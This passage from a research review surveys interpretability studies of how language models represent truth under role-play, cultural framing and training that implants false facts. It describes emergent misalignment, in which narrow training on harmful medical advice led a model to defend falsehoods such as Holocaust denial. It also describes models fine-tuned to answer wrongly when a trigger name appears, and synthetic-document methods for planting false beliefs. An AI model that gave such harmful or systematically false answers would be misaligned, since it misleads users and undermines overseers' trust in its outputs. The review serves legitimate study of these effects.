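over the rescaled rates q. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of Persian tokens and 2% of tokens from each of the other cultures. The rescaled rates are 0.75 and five times 0.05, so H is 0.96. A neuron that was equally active for all six would have an H of 1.79. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as culture-specific.

They found language-specific neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia, and removed any that appeared on both lists, which left an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons. In four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, most of the neurons were in the upper layers. Switching off the neurons for one culture made the model worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on text from the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons left after removing the language-specific ones accounted for about 76% of this effect. Switching off random neurons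 did almost nothing.

However, removing the neurons on both lists may not fully remove the effect of language. Each culture is paired with its own language, and a neuron that just misses the cut-off for the most language-specific 1% still counts as purely cultural. Some of the remaining neurons could therefore respond to Persian vocabulary that is common in proverbs but rare on Wikipedia.

Namazifard and Galke also report finding no neuron specific to all six cultures. The method makes this outcome very likely, because a neuron that is equally active for every culture has the highest possible entropy. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* did find neurons that contribute to all cultures.

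The experiment measured the damage only by how well the models predicted text. A model that has lost its Persian neurons may get worse at Persian idioms, style or facts, and this measure does not show which. The experiment also did not test whether the models still accepted the same claims about Persian myths.

### Selecting a claim without storing it separately

Temporal heads are fairly good evidence for a component that selects among stored facts, and culture neurons are weaker evidence for something similar. Neither shows that the selected facts are stored separately from other facts. A network could store all its facts together and use different components to retrieve different kinds. Disabling one of those components would then make some facts harder to retrieve without erasing them.

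The two possibilities would produce different errors. If a network lost a part that selects Norse mythology, it might answer Selene when asked for the Norse moon deity, but it should still connect Máni with the moon when asked about him by name. If it lost a separate store of Norse mythology, it should fail on both questions. Park and colleagues' results look more like the loss of a selector. Steele and colleagues' results for characters' beliefs do too, although the text in that study supplied both answers.

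The studies of grammar, common sense and circuits do not establish that networks store conventions separately either. They give some support to the idea that conventions and universal facts share the same components, but they rely heavily on BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller and older than current models. The work on dates and cultures uses somewhat newer models, none with more than 12 billion parameters. Larger networks have more capacity to specialise, so they might divide knowledge differently.

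### Storage before and after post-training

Most people use models that first learned to predict text and were then trained to follow instructions (post-training). If post-training moved knowledge around, we could learn little about chatbots from findings about base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It used a version of Marks and Tegmark's patching test to map which tokens and layers pushed the answer to a false statement from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

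In the Llama models, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on almost every set of statements. The sets included conventions, such as city locations and Spanish translations, and universal facts about which of two numbers is larger. Mistral's maps before and after post-training were also very similar.

The correlations probably exaggerate the similarity a little. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the two maps agree automatically wherever both effects were weak. For "smaller than" statements, the largest difference at a single point was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps come from patching activations, so Hase and colleagues' warning about inferring storage from tracing also applies.

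Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but those copied in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations usable and add new ones at much the same tokens and layers. But Du and colleagues studied general instruction training, and training a model on a particular doctrine or a set of false claims could change it in other ways.

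## Beliefs adopted in role-play and beliefs put in by training

A language model normally answers that the Earth orbits the Sun, but gives the opposite answer when prompted to play Aristotle. A role-play prompt changes the perspective from which the model answers without changing its weights. Further training changes the weights and can make a model repeat a false claim even outside role-play. In both cases, researchers can check whether the truth signal changes with the answers.

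### Claims that Darwin would have accepted

The most direct evidence on role-play comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black. They used 15 personas: ten historical figures, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had Claude write 120 statements of each of several kinds. Two kinds matter most:

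- **Era-believed** statements are false today, but the persona would probably have accepted them. For Darwin in 1882, one is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves."
- **Era-false** statements are false today, and the persona would have rejected them too. "Barnacles are plants" would qualify, since Darwin studied barnacles for years.

Both kinds of claim are false and cover similar topics, so a difference in their scores should reflect what people accepted at the time. But the instructions to Claude excluded religious claims as unfalsifiable, so the frame is mostly outdated science and common errors.

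The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into character in four ways:

| Method | What the model receives | Answers identity questions in character |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A description of the person, their era, style and limits of knowledge | 100% |
| Examples in the prompt | Up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name | 50% |
| Persona fine-tuning | Training on 300 answers in character, plus the system prompt | 98% |
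| Character training | Training towards a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then on self-descriptions in character | Not listed |

For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The misaligned model is not playing a named character.

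### How far the truth scores moved

The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements. Fine-tuning can turn the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. They then put all the scores on a common scale:

position = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is a statement's score, F is the average score of false statements, and T is the average score of true ones. The rescaled score is 0 for a typical false statement and 1 for a typical true one. If F is −2 and T is 2, a statement whose original score rises from −1 to −0.8 has a rescaled score that rises from 0.25 to 0.30, a lift of 0.05.

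The researchers also tested behaviour by making the model assert a false claim, then either challenging it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asking a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Statements | Lift towards true | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Era-believed | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | Era-believed | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
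| Emergent misalignment | Falsehoods about historical atrocities | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning made the model sound like Darwin but barely changed the probe's truth scores for Darwin's errors. The model defended 65% of the truths that its character would have accepted, 14% of the falsehoods believed in the character's era and 0.5% of the falsehoods considered false at the time. The character's views therefore affected which falsehoods the model defended, but whether a claim was actually true had a much larger effect.

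The three lifts are not strictly comparable. The +0.28 comes from claims such as Holocaust denial and praise for Stalin, which mix factual and moral errors, while the 56% and 82% cover a wider set of false claims. The +0.124 is how much more era-believed statements rose than era-false ones at layer 30 of 80. This gap was +0.201 at layer 56, where the emergent misalignment figure was measured. Layer 56 is also the safer choice because, on statements in chat format, the original model's probe ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92 there but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

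Differences in the amount of training do not explain the contrast. The researchers trained one Llama model on 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace and another on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. The lift was 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the medical-advice model. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its false claims, while the medical-advice model defended 46%.

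However, defending a claim is not reliable evidence that the truth signal has changed. The misaligned models also defended everyday falsehoods, whose scores had hardly changed (+0.01 in Llama). Training may have made the models less likely to back down.

Character training is an intermediate case. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The trained model's truth direction had turned far from the original (cosine 0.40), so the result depends on how the researchers measured it. With the original probe and scale, the gap shrank from +0.201 to +0.04. When they kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 points using the trained model's own scores, the gap was +0.39.

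### Prompts spare a character's errors without making them true

A system prompt alone leaves the weights unchanged, so the original probe still applies. The prompt lowered the average score of every kind of statement. At layer 30, simple truths fell by 2.38 on the probe's raw scale, era-false statements by 1.88 and era-believed statements by 0.91. Because simple truths fell most, the drop probably reflects the format of the prompt more than any change in what the model treats as true. The difference between the drops for the two kinds of false statement, era-false and era-believed, is more informative. The researchers call this difference protection, and at layer 56 it was 0.86 on the raw scale and positive for all 15 personas.

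Some of this protection has little to do with the particular character. In Llama, 32 facts about the right person's life produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30. Facts about other people from the study produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts about unrelated subjects produced about a third of a point. Llama may therefore be responding mainly to a general historical setting and only slightly to the individual. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

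### A separate direction for what people once accepted

The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish era-believed statements from era-false ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.023, so the two probes' directions are no more aligned than random ones.

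Ordinary cosine similarity can mislead, but the probe scores support the same conclusion. On the truth probe, era-true statements averaged +0.41, era-believed ones −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97. If statements accepted in the past registered as true, the era-believed ones would score well above the era-false ones, but they scored slightly below them.

These results fit the hypothesis that the network has one shared truth signal and a separate signal for the frame. The network can distinguish an error that Victorians accepted from one they rejected along a direction that hardly affects the truth score. The results also fit the persona account of truthfulness, in which a model selects among sources it already represents. The researchers similarly suggest that role-play retrieves a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's wider picture of the world.

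The acceptance direction may still not be a full frame signal. It marks whether people once accepted a claim, whereas a frame signal should also register whether the model is currently speaking as Darwin. The direction could also reflect fame, since the aether, phlogiston and miasma appear in many histories of science, while the era-false statements include fabricated events that nobody has written about. The study does not test whether deleting the direction would stop the model from answering as Darwin. In the probe results for character training, 61% of the gap between era-believed and era-false statements remained after the deletion in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so most of the gap does not depend on this direction.

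The researchers caution that the truth probe may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than whether it is true. They also note that it was trained on plain facts, not on plausible old theories. The probe gives era-believed and era-false statements nearly equal scores, which is some evidence that it isn't tracking likelihood, since "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" must be far more common in print than an invented error. But in-character text makes period beliefs more likely to appear, which could produce the protection effect without any change in a truth signal.

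### An earlier experiment: models that err for Bob

Researchers had already found that when a model gives a wrong answer, the correct one can still be read from its activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

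One set of questions is about whether Bob thinks a given city is in the Northern Hemisphere. Bob's rule is to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich, so he puts Sydney in the north and Chicago in the south. The questions are literally about Bob's opinion, so the expected answers for these two cities are correct under his rule but geographically wrong.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then applied them to prompts with Bob. In the middle layers, the probes usually continued to give the correct answer even though the model's output followed Bob's rule. They measured success as the share of the gap recovered between an untruthful floor and a truthful ceiling:

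share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and ceiling AUROC. When the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

In later layers, the probes sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the correct ones. The correct answer could still be recovered, since a probe trained directly on the truth in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them at a late layer may learn to predict the model's answer rather than the truth. A layer study of religious claims could make the same mistake, because a late-layer probe trained on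 science may also track the model's upcoming answer, which could make it seem that the model treats doctrine as true.

Bob is a simple frame, defined by one name and one rule for each set of questions, and the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question. Quirky models are therefore an easier case than sycophantic lying, where probes trained on plain facts failed. Varied wording also made the correct answer harder to read. In Mistral 7B, the best method's share fell from 87% with one template to 71–83% with a mixture of templates, depending on the version of the probe.

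### Teaching a model a false fact

If role-play leaves the truth signal mostly in place, training might still move it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact:

- a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible
- AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits selected weights
- synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, papers and textbook passages that take the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

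They chose claims at four levels of plausibility. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false reports of earlier events, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or contradictions of basic science (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

Weight editing did poorly throughout. As with ROME, it often changed one consequence of a fact without producing a consistent set of beliefs. Document training worked much better. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven. These models usually kept to the new fact when another model argued against it over four turns, and longer reasoning made little difference.

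A standard truth probe at layer 35 gave similar results. After document training, it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most implausible claims. The prompted models showed the same reversal, which seems to conflict with the role-play results.

However, the prompts differ. "You are Charles Darwin" gives the model a speaker whose errors it can report, while a prompt designed to convince presents the falsehood as a fact about the world, with no speaker to attribute it to. The statements differ too, because Slocum and colleagues scored answers to questions about a claim the prompt had just explained. Their prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so a high truth score can disappear by the next turn.

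Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether anything in the activations still distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. The implanted truths kept the probe from succeeding just by detecting synthetic training. The probe identified most of the false facts. It missed all of the false claims about later events and three of the five about earlier ones, so only the most plausible falsehoods had become indistinguishable from truths to a linear probe.

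When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe down into learned features, they found that some of the features that counted against truth respond to hypothetical scenarios. The network may therefore represent some implanted facts partly as suppositions, much as it might represent the contents of a story. Another feature responded to how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may instead have detected their style.

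Behaviour also varied between tasks for the most implausible claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but labelled it false when prompted to find errors in a text that stated it. People treat the physics of a science-fiction novel in roughly the same way.

### Repeated misinformation and the last layers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, looked at where such a change appears in the network. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, and varied the share of the text that gave a plausible wrong answer. They counted a fact as flipped when the wrong answer became more probable than the right one.

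When 10% of the text was false, the models favoured the wrong answer for 5% to 9% of items. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to more than 55% when 90% or more was false. Vague or unmatched answers did not become more common, so the models switched from the right answer to the wrong one without passing through a stage of uncertainty. Answers tended to flip suddenly after a long stable period. When all the text was false, the first clear shift came after about 1,000 training steps.

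Most of the change seen with the logit lens was in layers 25 to 36 of the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model. When all of the text was false, the right answer's raw score at the last layer was on average 7.3 lower than the wrong answer's. When only 10% was false, it was about 3 to 4 higher in the late layers. Copying activations from the clean model into the altered one restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers.

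This is weak evidence about storage, because the logit lens and swaps at the end of the prompt tend to point to late layers in unaltered models too, as they did for mythological names. The layer at which the wrong answer took the lead also varied widely between facts. The model began to favour the wrong answer at layer 9 in a question about zebras and okapis, but ranked "cheetah" above "tiger" as the fastest animal until layer 26.

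Churina and colleagues did not use a truth probe, so their results do not show whether the models came to represent "the tiger is the fastest animal" as true. In Russian, the altered models became less accurate, but they gave the specific wrong answer less often than in English and gave more ambiguous answers, so at least part of the change was tied to the language of training. Heavy training also damaged the models more generally. They became much worse at a common-sense test and eventually justified their wrong answers with repetitive fragments.

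The items include universal facts, such as the atomic number of gold, and conventions, such as the capital of France and the word "puck". The layer results average over both, so they cannot show whether conventions are easier to overwrite.

### Four models, four accounts of the same people

An isolated false fact is a poor substitute for a belief system. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closer by training copies of Qwen3-32B on four rival accounts of why people use AI assistants. In one account, most users want to help others; in another, most want to exploit them; in a third, users mainly pursue their own legitimate goals; and in the fourth, they simply want to finish a task.

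The four sets of documents were unusually well matched because they all came from the same 1,625 scenarios, with the same roles, tasks, document types and names. In one scenario, a product manager asks for help with a strategy document. In one version she is improving access for disabled users, and in another a manager is deceiving executives to get a bigger budget. Each copy of the model trained on more than 12,000 documents from a single account.

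Kumar and colleagues used the method of Bürger and colleagues to find a general truth direction in the original model, then applied it to the trained models without refitting it. They had fitted the direction to statements about city locations and Spanish translations, along with their negations, which have nothing to do with the motives of AI users. At layer 49 of each trained model, the claims of its own account scored as truer along this direction than those of the other three accounts.

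Several checks make this more convincing than a single high score:

- The direction still worked on ordinary statements after training, with a median AUROC of 0.96 on held-out examples.
- The result held for nine separate claims from each account as well as for rewordings of its main claim.
- Negating the claims lowered the scores for a model's own account relative to the scores for the others, in all 12 trained models (four accounts, with three training runs each).

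The negation check is evidence against simple word association, because adding "not" to a statement leaves most of its words unchanged. Likelihood could still explain the result, since a model trained on one account should assign a lower probability to its negation.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that training can attach a new account to an existing truth direction. The direction came from conventions about places and words, yet it separated each model's own account from competing accounts. This result would be unlikely if a network had a separate truth signal for each belief system.

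But each of these copies learned only one account, and nothing in its documents required it to keep that account separate from a rival, unlike a single model that has learned about four religions. The new claims also conflicted less with what the original model had learned than false claims about gravity would, because the predominant motive of AI users is not a settled fact. Even when documents from the exploitative account made up only 1% of the training tokens, the model's stated answers endorsed that account's claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

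### When a claim stays tied to its frame

These experiments suggest that a claim tends to stay within the frame supplied by a prompt when the model has firm knowledge to the contrary, as with Darwin's aether. A claim is more likely to become the model's own view when varied training documents assert it as plain fact and little in the earlier training contradicts it, as with the accounts of AI users.

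Labelling a claim as false or fictional often does not stop a model from coming to believe it during training. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found this in *Negation Neglect* when they fine-tuned models on documents that carried such labels. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal. Models trained on documents denying this still predicted that he would easily beat an amateur sprinter, according to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Naming the real winner reduced belief more than a bare warning did, but with corrections like this the average belief rate across six false claims was still 39.9%.

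Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that represent the claim as true. A model can learn a solution that includes the negation, but further training tends to undo it. If this applies to other ways of framing a claim, a model trained on a newly invented mythology might assert its contents as fact, even if every document called them myths.

Models nevertheless seem to keep Thor separate from the physics of thunder. A likely reason, though none of these studies tests it, is that ordinary training text contains both accounts, so tracking which one a passage uses helps prediction. Such tracking helps much less with documents about Sheeran's imaginary medal. If this explanation is right, models should most reliably keep a myth separate from fact when both the myth and the science it conflicts with are well documented. They would be more likely to treat an obscure doctrine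 as plain fact if no other text discusses its subject.

A frame can also leak after training has established it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept any fact that appears inside a special tag in the prompt. The tag works like "In Norse mythology", except that the model is supposed to adopt what follows as true. The researchers used a relative of the logit lens to measure how strongly the activations marked false statements as false:

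| Model | Falsity signal inside the tag | Falsity signal without the tag | Still holds the tagged claim after two rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.74 | 0.6% |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | 0.00–0.01 | 0.31–0.34 | 47–55% |

Training almost eliminated the signal for statements inside the tag, as intended, but it also removed about four-fifths of the signal for the same statements without the tag. Some of that loss may come from the lens, which the researchers fitted to the original model and applied unchanged to the trained ones. If the loss is real, teaching a model to accept claims within a frame can also weaken its rejection of those claims outside the frame.
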